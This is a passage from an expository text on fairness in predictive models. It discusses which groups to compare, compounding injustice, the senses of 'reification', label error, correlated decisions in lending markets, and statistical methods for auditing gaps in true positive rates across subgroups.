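Much of the dispute is about who should be compared with whom. For the first lender, each comparison gives a different result:

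| People compared | Measure | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who would repay | share approved | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Those who score 0.5 | share approved | 0 | 0 |
| The whole group | average score minus base rate | 0 | 0 |

Defenders of equal opportunity compare people by whether they would actually repay, and find that K's repayers do worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people by what the lender could reasonably have expected, and find no difference. Eva compares the groups' average scores with their base rates, and also finds no difference. If the lender could predict perfectly, the first two comparisons would be the same. When prediction is imperfect, the choice between them depends partly on who should lose out when the lender lacks information. A lender cannot act on facts it has no way to know, but K's repayers did nothing to deserve their low scores.

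Some scholars would compare even larger groups. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that an assessment of crime prediction should count the costs and benefits to a whole racial minority, including potential victims whom the model never scores. Hellman disagrees and gives the example of an exam. Of 100 women, 66 are well prepared, and 60 of those get an A. Of 100 men, 38 are well prepared, and only 16 of those get an A. An A is about equally good evidence of preparation for both sexes, and the order of the TPRs matches that of the base rates.

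The prepared men who got lower grades are weaker competitors for jobs, which helps unprepared men who never took the exam. Hellman argues that this benefit to other men could not make up for any unfairness to the men who took the exam. By the same reasoning, lower default losses for K as a whole would not make up for any unfairness to members of K who were rejected but would have repaid.

### When an injustice caused the base rates

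The other main disagreement is about whether it matters why the base rates differ. Suppose K's members repay less often because banks refused to lend to their parents and the state gave them worse schools. The lender's scores could still be perfectly accurate, and the scores, TPRs and rank agreement would be the same if the difference had an innocent cause.

Hellman thinks the cause matters morally, because using the effects of an injustice as a reason to treat its victims worse carries the injustice into another area of life. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. For example, a parole board might learn that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If it kept them in prison longer for that reason, it would add to the harm they had already suffered, even though its prediction could be correct. Hellman considers this a reason to hesitate before using such data,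 but does not propose a general ban.

Hedden accepts that an accurate predictor can contribute to unjust outcomes, but attributes the injustice to society or to how people use the predictions. Hedden's analogy is a congestion charge that is hard on poor drivers, which a government could keep while cutting income tax for low earners. Likewise, a society could keep the predictor unchanged and respond with reparations, tax changes or different decision thresholds for different groups. Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) also separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution.

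These positions may lead to similar policies. Hedden allows different thresholds as a response to background injustice, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards could sometimes improve the long-run distribution of wealth. The positions differ more on who has the duty to act. A lender that would be compounding an injustice has its own reason to change its decisions, but if the injustice lies only in the background conditions, the duty may fall mainly on the government.

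The choice of remedy also determines who pays. A lower threshold for K would put the cost on the lender and on borrowers who default, while a tax-funded programme would spread it across the population. The law may also restrict the choice. Hellman concludes that American public bodies cannot legally use different cutoffs for different races, but can plausibly use race to decide which other traits are relevant to a prediction. That could help a model identify more of K's repayers while keeping the same cutoff for K and J.

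## In what sense could a model reify a social hierarchy?

Wang and colleagues also claimed that a model whose TPRs follow base rates reifies a hierarchy, which is a separate issue from whether unequal TPRs are unfair in themselves. The claim could be about the model's outputs, their effect on society, or what people believe, and each version needs different evidence.

### Where the word comes from

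To reify something is to treat it as a thing. *Reification*, a history of the concept, dates the English word to the 1860s and derives it from the Latin *res* (thing) and *facere* (to make). The Hungarian Marxist philosopher György Lukács made reification a central term of social theory. He argued in the 1920s that under capitalism, relations between people come to look like properties of things. The price of a coat, for instance, looks like a fact about the coat, although it depends on how people organise work and trade.

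*The Social Construction of Reality* (Berger and Luckmann, 1966) gives the definition of reification closest to the one used here. People reify the products of human activity when they forget that humans made them and see them as something else, such as facts of nature or the will of God. A model could encourage people to make this mistake about their social arrangements, but a table of TPRs cannot show that anyone has made it.

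Other writers have used the word so loosely that Pitkin (1987), in *Rethinking reification*, counted over twenty meanings, some of them incompatible. Pitkin thought the word worked well in narrow uses, such as Stephen Jay Gould's complaint that psychologists reify intelligence when they assume that IQ tests must measure something. For broader uses, Pitkin advised writers to say what they mean each time.

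### Racial categories in machine learning

In research on algorithms, "reify" usually concerns the categories themselves. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) objects that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person rather than as a product of history and institutions. It warns that using racial categories uncritically can make people see them as natural kinds, and that this belief can strengthen racial inequality.

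Racial categories have changed often. Until 1960, US census interviewers decided which race to record for each person. People then began to choose their own, and since 2000 they have been able to choose more than one. The racial labels in the much-studied COMPAS data came from a county sheriff's office, and Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists who analysed the data, did not know how the office had assigned them. A subgroup's base rate and TPR both depend on decisions about whom to include.

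Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe a dilemma in which a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, which reinforces racial categories, but one that uses race, even to correct unfairness, treats those categories as real properties of people. They propose instead that an algorithm look for segregated groups in data on where people live and whom they know, and that developers apply fairness corrections to those groups. Hanna and colleagues doubt that this would work, because people would still interpret the new groups as races, and because race has real effects that researchers need to measure.

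If both sides of the dilemma are right, group-aware and group-blind models both reify race, regardless of their TPRs. Kendall's tau varies between models, so it must measure something narrower than reification in this sense.

### Three claims about a model

At least three claims about a model can go under the name of reification:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Mirroring: the model's results follow an order in the data | base rates and model results for each subgroup |
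| Perpetuation: using the model makes the order last longer or grow | people's later outcomes, with and without the model |
| Naturalisation: people come to see the order as natural | people's beliefs about the causes of the order, with and without exposure to the model's results |

Rank agreement is direct evidence only of mirroring, and it can miss mirroring that is present. A perfect classifier reproduces every difference in base rates in the data, but its TPR is 1 in every subgroup, so its tau is 0.

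To judge whether a model perpetuates a hierarchy, we need to compare it with what would happen without it. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve 80% of the people who would repay in one group and 50% in another. The bank replaces them with a model whose TPRs for these groups are 0.80 and 0.75. If the first group has the higher base rate, tau is 1 before and after the change, but the model approves many more of the people in the disadvantaged group who would repay. Someone who saw only the model's tau might conclude that it was entrenching a hierarchy when it was weakening one.

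To study naturalisation, researchers would have to ask people why they think subgroups differ. They could show some participants a model's results by subgroup, show others nothing, and compare their answers. Genetic ancestry tests are a similar case. Hanna and colleagues note that customers interpret ancestry as race even though geneticists warn against it.

Wang and colleagues use "reify" in more than one of these senses. They move from mirroring to perpetuation when they write that a higher correlation means more reification and entrenches disparities. Elsewhere they warn that always comparing other groups with white men can reify the idea that the privileged group is the norm, which is a point about naturalisation. Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) do not separate the senses either. In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, they write that the rank comparison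 is meant to reveal how social hierarchies are perpetuated, although it uses no data on what happens after a prediction.

### Is the order in the data a social hierarchy?

Even the claim about mirroring assumes that the base rates follow a social hierarchy. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, contrasts handedness with race and gender. If one employer rejected left-handed people, the decision would be arbitrary, but handedness would not determine anyone's place in society. Race and gender are different because they have limited people's access to work, education, credit and housing at once. A hierarchy in this sense is a pattern across many areas of life, so the order of base rates in a single task cannot show that one exists.

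In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) adds that dividing people by combinations of attributes is not the same as studying oppression. Racism and sexism disadvantage Black women, whether or not a dataset has columns for race and gender. Researchers can rank subgroups formed from any attributes, but they need knowledge from outside the dataset to tell whether the ranking reflects an injustice.

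For some labels, neither outcome is clearly an advantage. A commute of more than 20 minutes may mean that someone cannot afford to live near work, or that they can afford a large house in the suburbs. If TPRs follow base rates in the travel-time task, it is unclear which subgroups the model would be placing at the top of a hierarchy.

Income has a clearer direction, but the order can depend on the cutoff. Take two invented groups:

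| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Earn more than $50,000 | 45% | 40% |
| Earn more than $100,000 | 10% | 20% |

E has the higher base rate at the first cutoff and F at the second. If TPRs followed base rates at both cutoffs, tau would be 1 each time, and the same reasoning would imply that the two models were reifying opposite hierarchies. Researchers could check whether the ranking reverses in this way by repeating the comparison at several cutoffs.

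### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The recorded base rates can also differ from the real ones. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups use illegal drugs, but police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest a quarter of its users, compared with a tenth of the other group's. The recorded base rates are then 5% and 2%. If a model's TPRs followed this order, they would reflect the difference in policing, since both groups use drugs at the same rate. Kong attributes racial disparities in risk scores such as COMPAS partly to disproportionate policing.

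In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a case of label error in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

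The researchers then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The costs were recorded accurately, so the mistake was to use them as a measure of need.

TPRs calculated with cost as the label would measure how well the model finds expensive patients. Sick patients whom it missed because their care was cheap would count as correct rejections. Neither a low tau nor equal TPRs would reveal this problem, which Obermeyer and colleagues found only by comparing the scores with a second measure of health.

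### Do small gaps add up?

Wang and colleagues argue that small, consistent gaps accumulate. Even if the labels are sound and the order does follow a hierarchy, that argument depends on how the decisions are linked. In this table, the TPR at every screening is 0.80 for one group and 0.75 for another.

| What a person needs | Chance with a TPR of 0.80 | Chance with a TPR of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| To pass all of five independent screenings | 0.33 | 0.24 |
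| To pass at least one of five independent screenings | 0.9997 | 0.9990 |
| To pass all, or at least one, of five identical screenings | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If people must pass all five independent screenings, the disadvantage multiplies, as in the compounding theorem from *Bias in Bios*. If they need to pass only one, the gap almost disappears, because nearly every qualified person passes at least one. If all five screenings are identical, they make the same mistakes, so the gap stays at 5 points.

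Creel and Hellman, whose work Wang and colleagues cite for this argument, are mainly concerned with many employers making identical decisions. If every employer uses the same software, a person it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. With five employers deciding independently, about 3 in 10,000 qualified people in the first group and 10 in 10,000 in the second would get no offer. If all five used the same software, those numbers would rise to 2,000 and 2,500. The gap between the groups is only part of the harm, because qualified people would still be rejected everywhere if both groups had a TPR of 0.80. Creel and Hellman say that the problem can persist even when a system meets the usual standards of group fairness.

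Their remedy is to keep several models that are about equally accurate and choose one at random for each decision, so that different people are rejected each time. This suits a job market in which applicants need only one offer from many employers. It could backfire in a hiring process with five stages, where more independent mistakes would push the chance of passing all five from 0.80 towards 0.33. Estimating the harm from a small gap therefore requires knowing how much the models' mistakes overlap and how many successes a person needs, and a single model's tau doesn't include either.

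### Fair lenders in competition

Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, prove that lenders can each satisfy equal opportunity and still produce a market in which the share of people who get at least one offer, among those who would repay, differs between groups.

In one of their examples, two lenders have plenty of data on one group, and each trains its own model for it. They have little data on the other group, so both buy the same model from an outside company. Suppose every model has a TPR of 0.80. If the lenders' mistakes in the first group are independent, both reject the same repayer 4% of the time, so 96% of repayers get at least one offer. In the second group the lenders always agree, so only 80% do. The market therefore has a TPR gap of 16 points, even though neither lender has one.

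The general formula for two lenders with equal TPRs across groups is

gap in access = σ<sub>1</sub> · σ<sub>2</sub> · |ρ<sub>0</sub> − ρ<sub>1</sub>|

Here ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about repayers in a group, and σ for each lender is √(TPR × (1 − TPR)). In the example, each σ is 0.4 and the correlations are 0 and 1, so the gap is 0.16. The gap can also arise because the lenders share more customers in one group than in the other, so that members of one group have two chances of a loan and members of the other have one.

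These results assume that a borrower needs only one offer. If borrowers needed both, 64% of repayers in the first group and 80% in the second would succeed, reversing the order.

Two groups can also have the same chance of getting a loan in the market as a whole even though every lender has a lower TPR for one of them. Suppose two lenders each have a TPR of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another. In the first group, both lenders miss the same 10% of repayers. In the second, each misses 20%, but only 10% are missed by both. Repayers in either group then have a 90% chance of at least one offer, although the first group ranks higher at both lenders. If each lender raises its TPR for the second group to 0.90, that group can move ahead in the market as a whole. So the fact that the same group ranks first at every lender is not enough to show that disadvantage is accumulating.

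Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often such corrections backfire, using about 890,000 loans from the company Lending Club. The data had no demographic information, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. In three experiments, two simulated lenders with different models or training data competed for the same borrowers. With 300 training examples, correcting each lender's model widened the gap in access in nearly 80% of runs. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 16% to 30% of runs. These figures don't measure how much the gap grew. In one run they describe in detail, it rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which would matter little to borrowers.

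### How decisions change later base rates

Benthall and Haynes describe racial inequality as a cycle. Society assigns people to racial categories and segregates them, segregation gives them different opportunities, and the unequal results then seem to confirm the categories. A model could become part of this cycle if its decisions changed people's later outcomes.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues, modelled one step of such a process in lending. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it by more. In the paper's simulations, repayment added 75 points and default subtracted 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if repayment is likely enough.

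The model can be applied to groups J and K from the earlier lending example. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next one by 5 percentage points, and that defaulting lowers it by 10. For someone whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change from getting a loan is

5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. It is +2 points for people with a score of 0.8 and −2.5 points for people with a score of 0.5. J starts with a base rate of 0.590 and K with 0.410, a gap of 0.180. After one round of lending, the results under three policies are as follows:

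| Policy | TPR in J | TPR in K | New base rate in J | New base rate in K | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who scores 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.600 | 0.414 | 0.186 |
| Also approve 24 people in K who score 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.600 | 0.408 | 0.192 |
| Reject 21 people in J who score 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.182 |

The original policy widens the gap, because more people in J get loans that help them. This is perpetuation, and in this example it occurs alongside a tau of 1. But equalising the TPRs by lending more to K widens the gap further, because half of the additional borrowers default. Lending less to J keeps the gap smaller, but only by denying people loans that would have helped them.

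The conclusion changes if defaulting lowers scores by less. If repaying added 10 points and defaulting subtracted 5, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying was above one-third. The original policy would then widen the gap to 0.201, and lending more to K would reduce it to 0.195. Whether lending more to K widens or narrows the gap depends on what happens to people after they get a loan, which TPRs don't measure. Liu, Dean and colleagues likewise found that fairness constraints can improve a disadvantaged group's scores, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

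Decisions can also preserve a difference in recorded base rates that doesn't reflect a real one. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but 60% of past arrests happened in the first. If a police department divides its patrols in proportion to past arrests, and every patrol makes the same number of arrests, 60% of new arrests will also be in the first district. Each year, the department's data will seem to confirm that it divided its patrols correctly. If it instead sends all its patrols to the district with the most arrests, the recorded difference will grow until the other district appears to have no crime.

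### The duty not to compound injustice

Hellman's idea of compounding injustice is a moral counterpart to these mechanisms. Hellman (2017) developed it in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* from a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept African American workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court objected that the system carried earlier discrimination into the present.

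The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* reports a similar example from a talk by Hellman. A bank refuses a woman a loan because her income is low, and her income is low because employers pay women less. The bank is not prejudiced against women and its information is correct, yet it gives her a second disadvantage because of the first.

Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways past injustice affects data. It can make the data inaccurate, for example when arrests reflect where police patrol, and better measurement helps with this. It can also cause real differences in skills, health or wealth, in which case a more accurate model will not solve the problem.

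A decision can breach this duty without prolonging a hierarchy, because the duty concerns how the decision treats the victims of an injustice. Refusing one loan may have no measurable effect on any group's base rate and still compound an injustice. Equal TPRs would not rule out compounding, since a lender could equalise them and still reject many people in K for reasons that stem from the mistreatment of their parents. A tau of 1 would not establish compounding either, because tau does not depend on what caused the base rates.

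Lippert-Rasmussen disputes the duty itself in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, arguing that some of the duty's appeal comes from a separate duty of proportionality. *Relative notions of fairness* discusses a related view, that decision-makers should discount differences between people that past injustice caused. Taken to its limit, this view could require a bank to approve a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, which would probably leave that person worse off. The view seems more reasonable for an employer, who can hire an applicant with less experience and provide the training that the applicant missed.

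## How should an evaluation test for reification?

An audit of a single model can test for mirroring and show whether unequal risk is enough to explain it, but testing for perpetuation and naturalisation requires evidence of what happens after the model makes its predictions. An evaluation should therefore start with the rankings, look for their cause, and then examine the labels and the later effects.

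### Counts, rates and intervals

Suppose a lender tests its model on 2,150 past borrowers from groups P, Q, R and S, with the base rates and TPRs from the first Kendall's tau example. (The numbers of borrowers are invented.)

| Group | Borrowers | Repaid | Base rate (95% interval) | Repaid and approved | TPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 (0.47–0.53) | 400 | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |
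| Q | 500 | 200 | 0.40 (0.36–0.44) | 140 | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) |
| R | 400 | 120 | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 90 | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) |
| S | 250 | 50 | 0.20 (0.15–0.25) | 30 | 0.60 (0.46–0.74) |

The 95% confidence interval for a TPR is roughly TPR ± 1.96 · √(TPR × (1 − TPR)/*n*), where *n* is the number of positives, not the size of the group. S has a quarter as many borrowers as P but only a tenth as many repayers, so its interval is about four times as wide. Groups with low base rates will often have wide intervals, which makes the bottom of the TPR ranking the least certain.

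The formula is unreliable when counts are small. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use this kind of approximation only if every relevant count is at least 30. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. The model missed only 20 repayers in S, so S falls below their minimum. A Bayesian interval for S's TPR runs from 0.46 to 0.72. This is close to the interval from the formula, but the two would differ more in a smaller group.

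Some groups are too small for an audit to detect even the most severe disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated these limits for selection rates. If a model predicts the negative class for half of the population, at least nine members of a group of ten must receive negative predictions for the difference to be statistically significant. If it predicts the negative class for 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, for the difference to be significant.

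The lender's tau is 0.67 and its max TPR difference is 0.20. An evaluation should report both, because tau doesn't measure the size of the gaps. The slope of a line fitted to TPR against base rate can reflect both the order of the TPRs and the size of the gaps between them. Here the line rises by about 5.5 percentage points of TPR for every 10 points of base rate. If all the gaps between TPRs were a tenth as large, the slope would also be a tenth as large.

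### How noisy is the order?

A different sample of borrowers might have produced a different ranking. The bootstrap estimates how much the ranking would vary. The lender draws 1,000 borrowers from P at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the other groups, recalculates all the rates and tau, and repeats the process a few thousand times. For the lender's data, the results would be about as follows:

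| Tau | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.67 | 64% |
| 0.33 | 18% |
| 0 or lower | 3% |

Agreement is therefore fairly certain to be positive in this population, but its exact strength is uncertain. The order is also much clearer for some pairs than for others. P has a higher TPR than S in over 99% of resamples, while R has a higher TPR than Q in about 84%. If the lender ranked one group above another only when the difference between their TPRs was statistically significant, P would rank above Q and S, the other four pairs would be ties, and tau would be 0.33.

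The bootstrap also shows when a ranking depends on trivial gaps. If the TPRs were 0.710, 0.700, 0.705 and 0.690, with the same numbers of borrowers, tau would still be 0.67 in the original data but would average only about 0.1 across resamples.

An auditor should choose a resampling method that suits both the statistic and the survey design. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* used 500 resamples stratified by race and outcome, which keeps the number of positives in each group fixed. This works well for an interval around a TPR, but it also keeps the base rates fixed, so an auditor studying tau should fix only the size of each group. If a survey covers whole households, as the American Community Survey does, the auditor should resample households instead of individuals, since members of a household tend to resemble one another.

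The bootstrap fails in very small groups. If a group has three positives and the model found all of them, every resample gives a TPR of 1, as if there were no uncertainty.

### Could the rankings match by coincidence?

Even if the lender knew every rate exactly, it would have only four groups to rank. Two unrelated rankings of four groups have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly and the same chance of being exact opposites. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so even a perfect match is not significant at the usual 5% level. For the lender's tau of 0.67, the p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. Testing more borrowers would narrow the intervals but would not change these p-values.

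Fisher's method, which Wang and colleagues used, combines p-values from several tests. It adds up their natural logarithms, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each test. Five perfect matches among four groups give

−2 × 5 × ln(0.083) ≈ 24.8

which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.006. Two perfect matches would already bring it down to 0.04.

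But the method assumes independent tests, and repeated splits of one dataset are not independent. In the extreme case, an auditor could copy one result five times and turn a p-value of 0.083 into 0.006 without learning anything. Repeated splits help show how stable a result is, but they don't add groups. An auditor can instead average the TPRs over the runs and test the averaged ranking once.

More subgroups make the test nominally more powerful. With eight, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.00005. But intersectional subgroups share attributes, so a single coincidence can affect many pairs. Suppose that marital status has a much larger effect than sex or disability on both base rates and TPRs, and that married people happen to rank higher on both. All 16 pairs of a married and an unmarried subgroup are then concordant. Even if the other 12 pairs are random, tau will average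 0.57, which has a p-value of about 0.06 in a standard test. The eight subgroups therefore provide little more evidence than a comparison of married and unmarried people would.

Better evidence would come from tasks in which subgroups rank differently by base rate, as they do for the two chest X-ray labels. If TPRs follow base rates through several such reversals, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

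### What should the model's tau be compared with?

A tau of zero is the natural reference only if TPRs would be unrelated to base rates when nothing is wrong. In many datasets they would still be related, because differences in risk can produce TPR gaps on their own, as Camp explains.

The lender can estimate the tau to expect by training the most accurate model it can on the same data, with group membership as an input, and checking that its scores are calibrated in every group. It should also train a group-blind version. Suppose the data follow the earlier example in which repayers have the same mix of credit histories in every group. The results at a threshold of 0.5 would then be close to these:

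| Model | P | Q | R | S | Tau | Max TPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated, group-aware | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Group-blind | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

The lender's tau of 0.67 is well above zero but below the tau of 1 for a model with calibrated scores, so the lender's model follows the base rates less closely than an accurate group-aware model would. The lender's model falls furthest short in Q, where its TPR is 9 points below the calibrated model's and the 95% interval excludes the calibrated model's value. Neither tau nor the max TPR difference identifies Q, because Q ranks neither highest nor lowest.

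The TPRs become equal when the model is group-blind, so their order depends on the use of group membership. If the order had remained, the other features would have caused it, perhaps because they reveal the group or reflect real differences in risk.

The lender should run all three models on the same resamples and calculate an interval for the differences between their TPRs. This cancels some of the sampling noise, because an unusual set of borrowers affects every model. The lender should also compare false positive rates, because a change in TPR alone does not show which model is better for a group. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership improved predictions overall in most settings, but it often raised or lowered a subgroup's TPR and false positive rate together.

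### Comparing people with similar scores or features

Pfohl and colleagues' weighted evaluation tests whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap in performance. The auditor first chooses a control variable *V*, such as the score. Everyone in the test data then gets a weight proportional to P(*A* = *a* | *V*), the probability that someone with their value of *V* belongs to subgroup *a*. The weighted population has the same mix of *V* as the subgroup. The statistic is

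*T*<sub>*a*</sub> = subgroup's performance − weighted population's performance

If *T*<sub>*a*</sub> is close to zero, the difference in *V* explains the gap.

To control for the score, the lender can divide its borrowers into three bands and approve only the highest:

| Score band | All borrowers | Repaid | Borrowers in S | Repaid | Borrowers in Q | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,100 | 660 (60%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 240 | 140 (58%) |
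| Middle | 630 | 189 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) | 110 | 50 (45%) |
| Low | 420 | 21 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) | 150 | 10 (7%) |

The overall TPR is 660/870, or 0.76, and S's TPR is 16 points lower. In a population with the same mix of scores as S, 50 people would be in the high band, 40 in the middle band and 160 in the low band. At the overall repayment rates, 30, 12 and 8 of them would repay, which gives a TPR of 30/50, or 0.60. This matches S's actual TPR, so *T*<sub>S</sub> is 0. S has a low TPR because many of its borrowers have low scores, and borrowers in S repay as often as others with the same score.

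Q's TPR is only 6 points below the overall TPR. But a population with Q's mix of scores would have a TPR of 144/184.5, or 0.78, so *T*<sub>Q</sub> is −0.08. In the middle band, 45% of Q's borrowers repay, compared with 30% of all borrowers. The scores understate how likely these Q borrowers are to repay, and the lender rejects them. Q is therefore the group whose scores need correcting, even though S has the larger raw gap.

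Each control variable tests something different:

| Control variable | Condition under which the gap should disappear |
|---|---|
| Features | the same features mean the same risk in every group, and the model is group-blind or optimal |
| Label | positives have the same mix of features in every group, as do negatives, and the model is group-blind |
| Score | the same score means the same risk in every group |

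Controlling for the label does not change a TPR gap, because TPRs are calculated only from people with a positive label. Controlling for the features or the score is more useful. For a group-blind model, controlling for the features tests whether group membership helps predict the outcome once the features are known.

A bad model can pass these tests. If the lender treated S as the redlining lender treated K earlier, giving everyone in S a score of 0.2, it would reject every repayer in S. *T*<sub>S</sub> would still be zero if other people with that score also repaid 20% of the time. Pfohl and colleagues warn that poorly fitted models with severe fairness problems can have scores that correspond to the same risk in every group. A group-blind model also gives people with the same features the same score, even if its scores are nonsense. If people with the same features have the same risk in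 every group, controlling for those features will not reveal the model's faults.

Controlling for features is also uninformative when the features identify the group almost perfectly, because nearly everyone who resembles members of S is in S, and the group is compared with itself. Before relying on *T*<sub>*a*</sub>, the lender should check that the groups' features overlap and that the model separates repayers from defaulters in S about as well as the available information allows.

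### Adjusting the gap for risk

*Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences* proposes an adjusted TPR to test whether people at equal risk are equally likely to be classified as high-risk. The adjusted TPR estimates what a subgroup's TPR would be if the subgroup had the same risk distribution as a reference subgroup. The paper applies the method to a model that predicts death within six months, which hospitals could use to refer patients to palliative care sooner.

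The adjustment changes the subgroup's mix of risks to match the reference, whereas the weighted evaluation changes the population's mix to match the subgroup. If the reference is all 2,150 borrowers, S's adjusted TPR is 0.76, because its repayment rate in each band equals the overall rate. But its actual TPR is still 0.60, and 20 of its 50 repayers don't get a loan. The lender should report both figures, because the adjusted TPR describes how equally risky people are treated and the actual TPR is the share of people who would have repaid that got loans.

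Adjusting fully for risk can make very large gaps look justified. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* gives an example in which everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the TPR and the false positive rate are both 100% in the first group and both 0% in the second. The difference in risk explains the whole gap, but two percentage points is a weak reason for treating the two groups so differently.

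The paper's own criterion limits how much a difference in risk can justify. For TPRs, it requires

TPR of a subgroup − TPR of everyone else ≤ λ × difference in average risk

The average risks are calculated over actual positives only. The limit applies when the subgroup has the higher average risk. If its average risk is lower, its TPR should not be higher. A λ of 0 allows no gap, and a very large λ allows almost any gap that accompanies a difference in risk.

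In the lender's data, the TPR is 0.77 in P, Q and R combined and 0.60 in S, a gap of 0.17. If the repayment rate in each score band is used as the risk, the average risk among repayers is 0.53 in the other groups and 0.44 in S. The TPR gap is acceptable only if λ is at least about 1.9. For false positive rates, the paper derives the corresponding λ by adding the costs of a false positive and a false negative, then dividing by the cost of a gap between groups. An auditor who uses the criterion therefore has to state how bad unequal error rates are compared with individual mistakes.

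With a single threshold of 0.45 on the COMPAS scores, the TPR was 72% for Black defendants and 49% for others, and justifying the error gaps required a λ of about 3. With thresholds of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.40 for others, the TPRs were 63% and 61%, and a λ near zero was enough to pass.

The paper also describes a scan that searches combinations of attributes for the worst violation. To test it, the researchers raised the scores of a randomly chosen subgroup in the COMPAS data. When this bias was subtle, the scan found the subgroup more accurately with intermediate values of λ than with zero or very large values. When λ was zero, ordinary gaps between groups with different base rates obscured the bias. When λ was very large, the criterion did not count it as a violation. This is some evidence for partial adjustment, although the bias was artificial.

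### Very small subgroups

The lender has only four groups, but an intersectional audit can have thousands. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 2,592 subgroups, formed from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A test set of 10,000 people would contain fewer than four people per subgroup on average. If a subgroup has one positive, its TPR is either 0 or 1, so ranking such subgroups by TPR is meaningless.

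Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for a fairness measure. It should not set a lower standard for disadvantaged groups, it should apply one idea of fairness consistently, and it should not reward developers for collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong. Measures that weight each group's gap by its size can fail the first requirement, because they allow small groups to have large gaps.

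Tau gives every pair of groups equal weight, whatever their size, but a low tau should never be a target in itself, because tau can fall without making anyone better off. For example, if the lender lowered P's TPR from 0.80 to 0.59 by rejecting good borrowers, tau would fall from 0.67 to −0.33. Testing on less data could also reduce a high tau, because noise can change the order of the groups.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest testing whether a model performs well enough for every group, instead of equally well. Their "optimist" assumes that performance is adequate until the data show otherwise, while their "pessimist" assumes the reverse. Both use the limits

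TPR ± 1.64 · √(TPR × (1 − TPR)/*n*)

They used accuracy in their examples, but the formula works for the TPR if *n* is the number of positives. For S, the limits are 0.49 and 0.71. These are the lowest lower and upper limits of the four groups, so they determine the results for the whole model. The optimist would accept a claim that the TPR is at least 0.71 in every group, and the pessimist would accept only 0.49. The gap between the two values shows how uncertain the TPR for S is.

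The optimist's test can give a better result when there is less data on a group. If S had 200 repayers and the same TPR, its limits would be 0.54 and 0.66, so the optimist's result would get worse and the pessimist's would improve. However, in experiments on 18 datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both results tended to improve as they added data on the critical group, because the model's predictions also improved. The pessimist's test is still the safer choice when a low TPR would do serious harm.

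For small subgroups, Wang and colleagues suggest showing error bars and adding results for a larger group that contains the subgroup. They also recommend choosing which subgroups to compare based on what is known about their history and circumstances, rather than picking those with the highest and lowest numbers. Choosing pairs this way also reduces the multiple testing problem. Eight subgroups form 28 pairs, and an auditor who tests them all at the 5% level should expect one or two significant differences even if all the true TPRs are equal.

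### Disadvantage that comes from a combination

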